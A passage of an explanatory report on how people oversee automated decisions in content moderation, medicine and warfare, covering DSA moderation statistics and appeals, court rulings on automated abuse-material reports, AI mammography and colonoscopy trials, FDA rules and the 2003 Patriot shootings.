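If a precision of 96 percent applied to all of Facebook's actions in the EU over six months, nearly 7 million of them would have been mistakes. The true number may be quite different because people made some of those decisions, but even a very good system makes a lot of mistakes at this volume.

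Facebook's systems missed almost half of the posts they should have flagged, which also suggests that Facebook is cautious about removal. A lower removal threshold would probably catch more of the missed posts but also take down more innocent ones. YouTube's recall is so low that its engineers may have calculated it differently from everyone else. YouTube still reported 99 percent accuracy, which shows why Wei and colleagues distrust that measure.

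Outsiders have trouble finding out how often a person took part in a moderation decision. In September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* held 3.8 billion statements of reasons from the previous 180 days, filed by 367 active platforms. The platforms had marked 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated, but that figure is a poor guide to automation on social media. *EU · DSA Transparency Database · Monthly*, a site that regroups the data, notes that a few marketplaces dominate the volume and that Google Shopping alone removes hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

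Social networks label their decisions inconsistently. TikTok marked 91 percent of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none that way, although their separate reports describe extensive automated moderation. X marked nearly all of its decisions as involving no automation, yet recorded them on the day users posted the content, a combination Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible.

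The reported number of decisions also varies. YouTube reported 30 million actions on user content under its terms but filed only about 170,000 matching statements in the database. The statements also leave out the post itself, to protect users' privacy. A researcher can therefore count removals, but only the platform can draw a sample of 3,000 and check whether they were right.

The DSA requires the largest platforms to break down their accuracy figures by language, which would help reveal a fault like the one with war reporting. In the first harmonised reports, only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 official EU languages. X covered seven, TikTok and YouTube reported by country instead of language, and Pinterest gave no breakdown.

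Companies write most of the rules themselves. In the first half of 2025, platforms based 99 percent of their moderation decisions on their terms and conditions rather than on a report that the content was illegal, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). The policy team therefore decides both what counts as gore and what confidence score the classifier must reach.

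### Who appeals, and who wins

In the DSA's first two years, users appealed against 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30 percent of them. The European Commission presents these almost 50 million reversals as evidence that users can now exercise their rights, but in each case the platform had already restricted a post or an account before it reversed the decision.

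The 30 percent reversal rate covers only decisions that users appealed, so it is not the error rate for all decisions. People who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal, so the reversal rate can be high even if nearly all removals are right. Many users with a good case may also never appeal, and their posts are not counted as mistakes. Appeals cannot replace a random sample, but they are good at revealing kinds of error that are too rare for the sample to include enough examples.

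Few disputes reach an outside body. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received more than 24,000 disputes from April 2025 to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It found about 12,400 eligible and decided more than 10,200. Its staff could examine the content in only 2,907 of the decided cases, and they disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of those cases.

In the other 7,378 cases, the platform did not supply the content, and the centre found for the user by default. Most of these users had lost their accounts. They won without anyone reviewing the platform's decision. Because the centre's rulings do not bind the platform, many presumably gained nothing. The centre says platforms still do not consistently tell it whether they have carried out its rulings.

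Where the centre saw the content, it overturned 52 percent of decisions to remove a post and 63 percent of decisions to leave one up. It disagreed with the platform in 70 percent of the cases about reported hate speech that had stayed online. It reviewed only 14 removals under the rule on violent or graphic content, which our photograph broke, and overturned six. As with internal appeals, users chose which decisions to challenge, so these figures don't measure the general error rate.

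Outside review is also slow, taking the centre 65 days on average. A Czech photographer challenged Facebook's removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Facebook's owner, Meta, restored the picture in March 2026. That delay may be tolerable for art, but a news photograph of an air strike would have lost most of its audience by then.

### The moderators and their replacements

Outsourced moderators have often worked under conditions that make careful judgment difficult. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024) cites the Bureau's earlier investigation of contractors, which found demanding or impossible targets, pay deductions and extensive surveillance. Some moderators in Colombia earned as little as £235 a month in 2022, compared with about £2,000 in Britain. A moderator who loses money by missing a target has good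 reason to accept the classifier's answer quickly.

The work can also injure moderators. In 2020, Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said that watching violent and abusive material had given them post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. A settlement does not establish how many moderators suffer such harm or how much of it the work caused. But a rule requiring a person to view every shocking video would expose moderators to this risk.

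Meta gives this kind of work as a reason for using more AI. In a March 2026 statement reported by RTÉ, it said that AI was better suited to repetitive reviews of graphic content and to areas such as drug sales and scams, where offenders keep changing tactics. It planned to rely less on outside contractors as it introduced the new systems over the next few years. The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026) quotes Meta's claim that the new systems "consistently perform better than our current methods of content enforcement".

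In an early test, Meta's AI systems detected twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams did, according to TechCrunch's *Meta rolls out new AI content enforcement systems*. Meta also expects them to remove fewer innocent posts. If both hold across Meta's rules, keeping a person in the queue just to correct errors would be hard to justify, since a reviewer who is less accurate than the machine tends to add mistakes. But solicitation is probably one of the easier subjects to judge, because an invitation to buy sex usually means the same thing whoever posts it, while the meaning of a picture of a wounded civilian can depend on who posts it.

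Meta says that experts will design, train, oversee and evaluate the systems, which would put them over the loop. It also says that people will keep a key role in the most critical decisions. Briefly's *Meta will move away from human content moderators* quotes appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement as examples. In the EU, Meta could not limit people's role to these cases, because Article 20(6) also covers an appeal over a single photograph.

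TikTok has made similar cuts. It planned to replace its 150-person moderation team in Berlin with AI and contractors, and the workers went on strike (The Guardian, *TikTok to replace trust and safety team in Germany with AI*, 2025). In July 2026 it announced about 300 job losses in Dublin, most of them in trust and safety, according to Eurofound (2026), an EU agency that tracks large restructurings. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that TikTok cited "the latest technological innovations" and possible outsourcing.

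Replacing employees with AI can remove human review, whereas a contractor may still look at the post, perhaps with less time and less knowledge of the country concerned. Companies often announce both changes together, so the number of jobs lost does not show how many decisions people no longer review.

The OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies news of the change as a hazard rather than an incident because the coverage described no actual harm. Harm from worse moderation would be hard to see from outside. A platform's next reports may show more removals, but without an independent sample nobody can tell whether the system found more forbidden posts or made more mistakes.

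### When no employee has opened the file

In the United States, what the police may do with a file can depend on whether a company's employee looked at it. American law does not require platforms to search for child sexual abuse material, but a company that finds some must report it to a national clearing house, which passes the report to the police. Google sent 547,875 of these reports in 2020. Employees confirm some of the software's matches before a report is sent, but the software sends other reports without anyone looking at the file.

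The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution generally requires police to obtain a warrant from a judge before a search. It does not apply to private companies acting on their own. Under the "private search" doctrine, police may repeat a private party's search without a warrant, provided they learn nothing new of significance. In the leading case, from 1984, courier staff opened a damaged parcel and found white powder before a federal agent examined it.

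A matched file is harder to classify, because someone at Google once looked at an identical file but nobody there has opened this user's copy. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a police officer should have obtained a warrant before viewing four such email attachments. The Second Circuit also rejected the private search argument in *United States v. Maher* (2024), for a file that Google had reported unopened. The Fourth Circuit followed in *United States v. Lowers* in March 2026. In that case, a Google reviewer had opened some of the files and a detective then opened others (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

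Other courts disagree. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits had already allowed police to open exact matches without a warrant, and the Eleventh Circuit joined them in July 2026. Wisconsin's highest court ruled similarly in January on a file that Snapchat's software had flagged, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *In eagerly-awaited decision, SCOW holds that police did not exceed scope* (2026).

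*CA11*, a case note on the July ruling, quotes the main arguments on both sides. The Eleventh Circuit reasoned that Google had used a computer so that one person would not have to confirm what another had already concluded. Courts that disagree compare an unopened file to a sealed envelope. They add that Fourth Amendment rights are personal, so an employee who looked at one person's copy has not searched anyone else's.

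The courts disagree about whether a company employee's earlier look can take the place of a judge's approval. Better software would not settle this, because the purpose of a warrant is to have someone independent of the police decide whether they may look. A judge can accept that exact matching is almost never wrong and still require a warrant.

The argument for skipping the warrant is weaker when a match is inexact. In *Johnson*, Google's software had flagged about 220 files that might have been altered copies of known videos. A detective opened three or four of them. After a prosecutor raised doubts, the detective asked a magistrate judge for a warrant, but the judge refused to sign one because he thought it was unnecessary. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had applied the private search doctrine to an inexact match, and it declined to be the first. It assumed that the detective had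 needed a warrant but allowed the evidence, partly because he had relied in good faith on the judge's advice.

A classifier's score would presumably be harder to defend than either kind of match. When a classifier flags a new image, no person has reviewed any copy of it, so the police have no earlier human judgment to rely on.

According to the petition in *Blocker v. United States* (2026), the Seventh Circuit held in May that a user had given up his protection by accepting terms of service that let the company review and disclose his files. His lawyers asked the Supreme Court in October to reject that reasoning. If it stands, police in the states the Seventh Circuit covers may be able to open a reported file whether or not anyone has looked at it.

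For now, a platform can remove much of the doubt by having an employee open the file before reporting it. Yahoo did so with every file it reported in *Brillhart*, while Google relied on a match for one of its four. This extra review protects the prosecution's evidence and may spare an innocent user a police investigation. But it also means another stranger looks through the user's files, and another employee has to watch the abuse of a child.

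### Fast removals and mistaken ones

The case for removing files without human review is strongest for known abuse files. An expert has already judged the content, an exact copy is just as illegal as the original, and more people can copy it every hour it stays online. But if the expert made a mistake, the software will repeat it for every copy until somebody corrects the database.

The photograph of the civilian is almost the opposite case. A newspaper, a human rights group and a supporter of the attack might all post the same image, and only the supporter may be breaking the rules. Matching would produce the same decision for all three posts. A classifier that also analyses the caption may do better, but it cannot detect that the newspaper has confirmed where and when the photograph was taken. A moderator's main job in this case is to correct the automated decision to fit the situation,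 and a target of 1,000 items a day makes that hard.

Many removals are not urgent, though platforms often justify automating them by the need for speed. On Pinterest, the median time between a user creating a post and the platform acting on it was 372 days. Cost is a better argument than speed for automation there, because waiting another day for a person to look would have made little difference to most of those posts.

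Where speed does matter, a platform can put a warning screen over the photograph or stop recommending it, rather than remove it, until a moderator has looked. This would limit the harm if the classifier is right and keep the photograph available if it is wrong. Users would still need a way to object, since a post the platform doesn't recommend may have hardly any readers. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about warning screens and demoted posts in March 2026.

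The person who hears an appeal has more roles than a moderator working through the queue. She can correct a mistake, explain the decision and give the user a human's attention. She needs the power to restore the post and enough time to read what the user wrote. If she only confirms the software's second decision, her role is nominal and Article 20(6) has achieved little.

Better software may let a platform replace many of its queue moderators and still remove fewer posts that broke no rules. But if the platform also replaced the people who hear appeals, users would lose the chance to explain their posts to a person. The woman who took the photograph knows where she was standing and why she published it, and her appeal may be her first chance to tell anyone.

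## Medicine: clinicians who approve, and software that acts without them

The FDA has authorised about 1,450 medical devices that use AI, mostly for radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. A clinician normally makes the final decision, but how much she can contribute depends on what the software has decided before she sees the case.

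### One mammogram under four designs

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram separately, and a consensus meeting settles any disagreement. In *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, a study of 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark, the first reader alone found 63.7 percent of the cancers and the two readers together found 73.9 percent.

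Suppose software misses a woman's small tumour and gives her scan a low score. The way the clinic uses the software determines whether anyone else can still find the tumour.

| Design | What the radiologist sees, and when | Who can still find the tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Second reader: software checks the scan as well as a radiologist | The images and the software's marks, either from the start or after she has recorded her own view | That radiologist |
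| Triage: the score decides how many radiologists read the scan | The images, the score and any marks, after the software has sorted the scan | One radiologist instead of two |
| Replacement of one of two readers | The images alone; the software's answer comes up only if the scan goes to a consensus meeting | One radiologist, who can send the scan to the meeting |
| Autonomous report | Nothing, because the software issues a normal result | Nobody, until the next screening or the first symptoms |

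In the first three designs, a radiologist is in the loop for the diagnosis. Under triage, however, the software decides whether a scan gets one reader or two, with no one in the loop for that decision. It uses a cut-off that somebody chose for the whole programme.

The opposite mistake, a high score for a healthy woman, reaches a radiologist in all four designs, as long as the autonomous system clears only scans it rates as normal. Automating normal results therefore removes the human check on missed cancers but keeps the one on false alarms.

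### The Swedish screening trial

The best evidence on triage comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to ordinary double reading or to reading with AI. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist in the AI group read each scan that the software gave a low or intermediate score, and two read each scan with a high score. The software also helped the radiologists read the images.

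About 90 percent of the AI group's scans went to a single reader. For 1,000 scans, that means 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, or 45 percent fewer. The actual reduction was 44.2 percent, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
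| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main result, published in January 2026, was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). The researchers had decided in advance to treat AI as no worse if it raised this rate by less than 20 percent. With AI, the rate was 12 percent lower, and the uncertainty range ran from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* credits AI with a 12 percent reduction, but the trial shows only that a large increase is unlikely.

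The rise in sensitivity is also easy to overinterpret. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus the ones that appeared later, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if no woman is spared a later diagnosis. Per 1,000 women, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers, but only 0.2 fewer appeared in the interval between screenings. Even if interval cancers had not fallen, sensitivity would have risen to about 78 percent. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding those earlier may help, but others might never have harmed the woman.

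Even so, radiologists did only slightly more than half as much reading and found more cancers, without raising more false alarms. The AI group got both triage and help with reading, so we can't tell from the trial which of them produced these results. The trial also didn't test removing the radiologist, since at least one read every scan.

ScreenTrustCAD, another trial, came closer to that. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result, and a high AI score sent the scan to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared it. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that AI with one radiologist found 4 percent more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2 percent fewer, a difference small enough to count as no worse. The AI was alone only in the first reading, because people at the consensus meeting still discussed the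 scans it had flagged.

Results outside trials look similar. In a German study of 463,094 women, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, and the share of women called back hardly changed, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. The women were not randomly assigned, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Whether doctors lose their skill

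Software that helps doctors find more may also make them worse at working without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that in late 2021 introduced software to highlight growths in the bowel. The clinics used it on some days and switched it off on others. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients. Afterwards, on days without the software, the rate was 22.4 percent.

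The software may not have caused this large drop over three months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of procedures in the study nearly doubled. Busier doctors or a different mix of patients could also explain the lower rate, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

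On days with the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, still below the old rate, which adds to the doubt. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. A change in patients or workload would also produce this pattern. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind that matters most, stayed about the same per procedure.

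A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies. The table shows the share of procedures in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

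| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the doctors' rate after using the software was no better or worse than before, so they had neither learned from it nor lost skill. Three of these seven doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase, which makes the group's result less certain.

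The evidence that skill fades within months is therefore weak, though every doctor in both studies had learned to do colonoscopies without AI.

### Doctors who get wrong advice

When software highlights a polyp, the doctor can look at the same spot and judge for herself. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, gives her a written diagnosis with reasons, and checking it may take as long as diagnosing the patient without it.

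Early trials tested whether such models help doctors. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors up to six written cases. Doctors with a model scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

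Doctors have since benefited more from these models. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors did better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after the doctors gave theirs. But doctors working with the AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with a model's advice available. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for those who got the unaltered advice. All 44 doctors had completed a course on using AI and were free to ignore the advice.

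In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 71 percent of questions correctly unaided and 83 percent with a language model. When a doctor's answer was right and the model's was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer 65 percent of the time.

That figure varied greatly with whether the model's advice came with a supporting citation. Doctors resisted 92 percent of the wrong advice when it had no citation, but only 35 percent when it had one. They also accepted good advice more often when it had a citation, 77 percent of the time instead of 34. The questions with citations may have differed in other ways from those without, and there were fairly few cases in which the doctor was right and the model was wrong. Still, although citations helped people review court documents, these results are a reason for caution in medicine, where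 a cited paper can be genuine and still not apply to the patient.

A doctor who makes the same mistake as the software might have made it without the software's advice. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists diagnosed the same lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and in 93 of those the pathologist gave the same wrong answer. In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right without AI but changed the diagnosis to match the software. Some samples are hard for everyone, so a reviewer can be independent of the software and still miss much of what it misses.

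### The American exemption for advice that a doctor can check

The American statute of 2016 that rewards developers for keeping a clinician involved exempts their software from device regulation only if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test or a pattern such as a heart trace.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
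- It supports or advises a health professional, not a patient.
- It enables the professional to review the basis for its advice independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA sets out its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. Software that reads mammograms fails the first condition, however carefully a radiologist checks its results. A program that drafts a radiology report from the radiologist's written findings can avoid FDA oversight, but one that also examines the image to produce those findings cannot.

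Whether software counts as a device also depends on how urgent its prediction is. Software that estimates a patient's future risk of a heart attack from her weight, smoking history and test results can avoid oversight. If the same software predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, it is a device, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning. Under the guidance, software that detects sepsis and sounds an alert is also a device, even though Duke University's team once worked to keep its sepsis warning within the exemption. National Law Review points out that "time-critical" could describe much of health care.

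The 2026 guidance is looser in one important way. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the 2022 version expected software to offer a doctor several options. The FDA now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the other conditions hold. Developers therefore don't have to pad a list with bad options. The change also removes a small prompt to think, because a doctor who sees only one option can accept it without comparing it with others.

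Cooley, a law firm, complains that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 article from an aerospace institute. That is a fair criticism of the footnote, but the trials with planted errors now provide better evidence for the concern.

The fourth condition is hard for opaque models to meet. The FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the developer built and tested the algorithm, along with the patient-specific information a doctor needs to judge the advice. In one FDA example, software reads a patient's records and latest mammogram report, then lists options for follow-up. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites, and the doctor has plenty of time. The software is still a device because the doctor cannot tell which information it used, whether the developer tested it on independent data or which factors mattered most for this patient.

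A large neural network's advice may not reduce to a short list of factors that a doctor can check. A language model will write an explanation on request, but the explanation may not match how it reached the answer. Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) advises developers of "black-box" language models to expect device regulation. A developer might reply that a doctor can judge the advice against the cited studies without knowing how the model works, much as she would judge a colleague's advice. The FDA's guidance leaves some room for that argument, because it lets developers use other methods as long as the doctor can review the basis for the advice.

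The exemption also still depends on the developer's intention, and requires no evidence that doctors catch mistakes. A citation under each recommendation helps a developer qualify, but it may also persuade a doctor to drop a correct diagnosis. In exchange for the exemption, the FDA could ask for a test of how often doctors catch planted errors.

The agency is considering a different approach for generative AI. In August 2026 it asked for comments on a discussion paper (FDA, 2026). The request drew hundreds of responses, according to Reuter's *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (2026). The discussion paper grades each function on two scales, how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the examples. Software that prescribes antibiotics on its own for a confirmed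 throat infection ranks below software that starts stroke treatment on its own. Advice to patients may rank higher than the same advice to doctors, since patients can't check it.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. As part of that monitoring, clinicians would review a sample of real outputs, which would put them over the loop. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, has lobbied for this approach. The FDA's paper is not guidance and changes no rules.

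### Software that acts without a clinician

Some products already leave individual decisions to software. UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, helps people with type 2 diabetes adjust their medication. A clinician first sets the treatment plan. The patient then reports readings to a language model by voice or text and receives new instructions under the plan, according to McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens*. Innolitics describes the product as a conversational interface to a fixed protocol, so the clinician's rules determine the dose, not the language model.

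In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, to screen for diabetic eye disease. It was the first device authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image. An assistant in an ordinary doctor's office photographs both eyes. The software then gives an instruction to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months, unless the photographs are too poor to read. The FDA has since authorised competitors, including EyeArt and AEYE-DS.

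In the trial behind the 2018 decision, which enrolled 900 people, the software detected 87 percent of those with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 91 percent of the rest. If a clinic screened 1,000 patients, 100 of whom had more than mild disease, the software would refer about 80 people without it to a specialist, who could correct the mistake. It would miss about 13 people who had it, and they would be told to come back in a year. The main safeguards are that the software rejects poor photographs, patients are screened again every year, and only adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of this eye disease are eligible.

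ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when it classifies an X-ray as normal with high confidence, and a radiologist reads the rest. A hospital first runs it on old images and then under supervision before letting it work alone. When Danish researchers led by Louis Plesner tested it on X-rays from 1,529 patients, it cleared 28 percent of the normal ones and wrongly cleared about 1 percent of the abnormal ones. Because most of the X-rays were abnormal, it would have reported only about 8 percent of the total without a radiologist.

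Utah has gone beyond medical images with a pilot, announced in January 2026, in which software from a company called Doctronic renews prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for approved experiments. The software questions the patient, checks the prescription history and decides whether to renew. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs for long-term conditions, and the software can renew only those that a clinician has already prescribed to the patient. Painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections are excluded. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acts alone in that class. The software must pass doubtful cases to a doctor.

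Checking 250 renewals is a sensible start, but it reliably reveals only fairly common faults. If doctors find no mistakes in 250, they can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below about 1.2 percent. A fault that affects one renewal in 1,000 has only a 22 percent chance of appearing in that sample. Finding it would take continued sampling after the software starts to act alone, as well as reports from pharmacists and patients.

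### Insurers that refuse treatment

American health insurers also use software to help decide whether a treatment is medically necessary, and so whether to pay for it. In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months using a system that let them sign refusals in batches, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Patients of another insurer, UnitedHealth, have sued over software that predicts how long someone will need nursing care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company cut off payment based on the prediction, while UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions.

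California responded with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. It forbids insurers to let software deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, must make that decision. Insurers may still use software, but it must use the patient's own history and circumstances, not only group data. Texas has also barred insurers from using automated systems to make such refusals. Arizona's law requires a medical director to review each refusal personally and use independent judgment.

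These laws require a doctor's involvement in denials, which can hurt the patient, whereas a mistaken approval mostly costs the insurer money. Autonomous eye screening does the reverse, because a specialist sees the patients with alarming results but no doctor sees those whose disease the software missed. Cost explains much of this, since most screening results are normal and a doctor who checked them all would be doing the work the software was meant to save.

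SB 1120 sets no minimum time for the physician's review. The doctors at Cigna were licensed, so requiring a licensed doctor to decide would not by itself have slowed them down. A reviewer on the insurer's payroll needs more protection from targets than a radiologist does, because an insurer gains from a quick refusal, while a hospital normally gains nothing from a missed cancer.

### Removing the clinician where software does better

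One argument for taking the clinician out of the loop is that, in some trials, a model alone did at least as well as a doctor who used it. In such cases, patients pay for a review that does not make the diagnosis more accurate.

Access is a stronger argument, because without the software patients often get no examination at all. In a trial in Baltimore, researchers assigned 164 young people with diabetes either to autonomous eye screening at their regular appointment or to a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the first group completed the examination, but only 22 percent of the second group did within six months. Software that misses 13 percent of disease can therefore still find far more of it than referrals that most patients don't complete.

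The language-model trials are weaker support because someone had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts before the model saw the case. In a clinic, the doctor has to notice that the patient is limping or has left something out. A high score on a written case shows that a model can reason from good notes, which is useful, but it doesn't establish who would take those notes in practice.

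Autonomous software also checks only for the conditions it was designed to detect. A program that screens for diabetic eye damage may clear a patient who has another eye disease that a specialist would have noticed. Whether this counts against the software depends, again, on what screening the patient would otherwise get. The risk is greater if patients take a clear result to mean that their eyes are healthy.

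Software can also make the same mistake at every clinic on the same day, after a faulty update or with a new type of camera, whereas a tired radiologist's mistakes are limited to her own work. This is a good reason for someone to audit results, though not necessarily for a doctor to check each one. An auditor who compares hundreds of clinics would probably notice a sudden fall in referrals before any single doctor did.

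The auditors and the doctors who handle the difficult cases will still need to know how to read a scan. Junior radiologists learn what disease looks like partly by seeing a great many healthy chests, and a hospital that automates the normal X-rays takes away much of that practice. The hospital could set aside some normal X-rays for trainees to read, but this would use up part of the time the software saves.

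## Warfare: operators who approve targets or can stop an attack

A radiologist can look at the same mammogram the software analyzed, but an officer who approves an air strike usually cannot visit the targeted building. She relies on video, intercepted calls and databases that software may already have sorted, and if those are wrong, she may have nothing else to check them against.

### An attack, step by step

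Take the building that an army's software lists as a probable enemy command post. Armies organise the work differently, but an attack on it typically goes through six steps:

- Find: drones film the area, and other sensors pick up phone signals near the building.
- Identify: analysts or software work out what the building is and who uses it.
- Propose: someone nominates it as a target, with its location, the evidence, a suitable weapon and an estimate of the civilians a strike might kill.
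- Approve: a commander, often with a lawyer's advice, decides whether to attack.
- Strike: a crew releases the weapon, which may steer itself to the building.
- Assess: analysts study new footage to see what the weapon hit.

Soldiers call this sequence the "kill chain". *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) reports that the American military has a 230-page manual on identifying and approving targets, which warns that carelessness can have "negative strategic repercussions".

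The commander who approves an attack must make the most difficult judgments under the law of war. She must have good grounds to believe that the building is a military objective, judge that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive compared with the military advantage, and take feasible precautions to reduce that harm. Her judgments depend on the earlier steps. If the building is really a school, she may carefully weigh the risk to the neighbours and still approve an unlawful target.

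Assessment after a strike often reveals less than it seems to. Footage of a ruined building shows that the weapon hit it, but not whether the building was a command post.

Software can take over different steps, which produces three arrangements.

| | Software proposes targets | Defensive system in automatic mode | Weapon chooses a target after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A list of suspected command posts | A ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles | A missile that searches an area for enemy aircraft |
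| What the person decides | Whether to attack each target | When to switch the system on, and whether to stop it | Whether to launch, where, and against what kind of target |
| If the person then does nothing | No strike | The system fires | The weapon attacks whatever it recognises |
| Position | In the loop | On the loop | Over the loop before launch, out of the loop afterwards if nobody can recall the weapon |

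### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot, an American air defence system, can fire on its crew's order or automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. A British board of inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They checked for the transponder signal that identifies friendly aircraft and got none, probably because the Tornado's transponder had lost power. The battery's own communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew had limited information about what else was in the air. The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation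 missiles were also too broad for the threat Iraq posed.

That crew was formally in the loop, but everything on the screen supported the computer's mistake. If they had held fire and the computer had been right, the missile might have killed them. Their training had also focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms.

On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot. According to the military analyst Paul Scharre in *Army of None* (2018), the system tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist. A commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers, apparently as preparation. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people on the loop could have stopped it, but they did not realise that it was about to fire.

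In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance. It found that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained crews to trust the software. This made sense for the heavy missile attacks Patriot was designed for. In Iraq, however, Patriot crews dealt with nine missile attacks while allied aircraft flew some 41,000 missions.

With those numbers, even a very good classifier would be dangerous. If it mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would raise about four false alarms during the war alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be for friendly aircraft. A crew member who knew only that the classifier was 99.99 percent accurate on friendly aircraft would probably not expect so many of its alarms to be false.

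A veto therefore has little value unless the operator has enough time, has evidence from another source, and knows what the system is about to do. The Tornado's crew died even though the operators had a minute, far longer than the half second that Singer reports for C-RAM.

### Experiments with aircraft and drones

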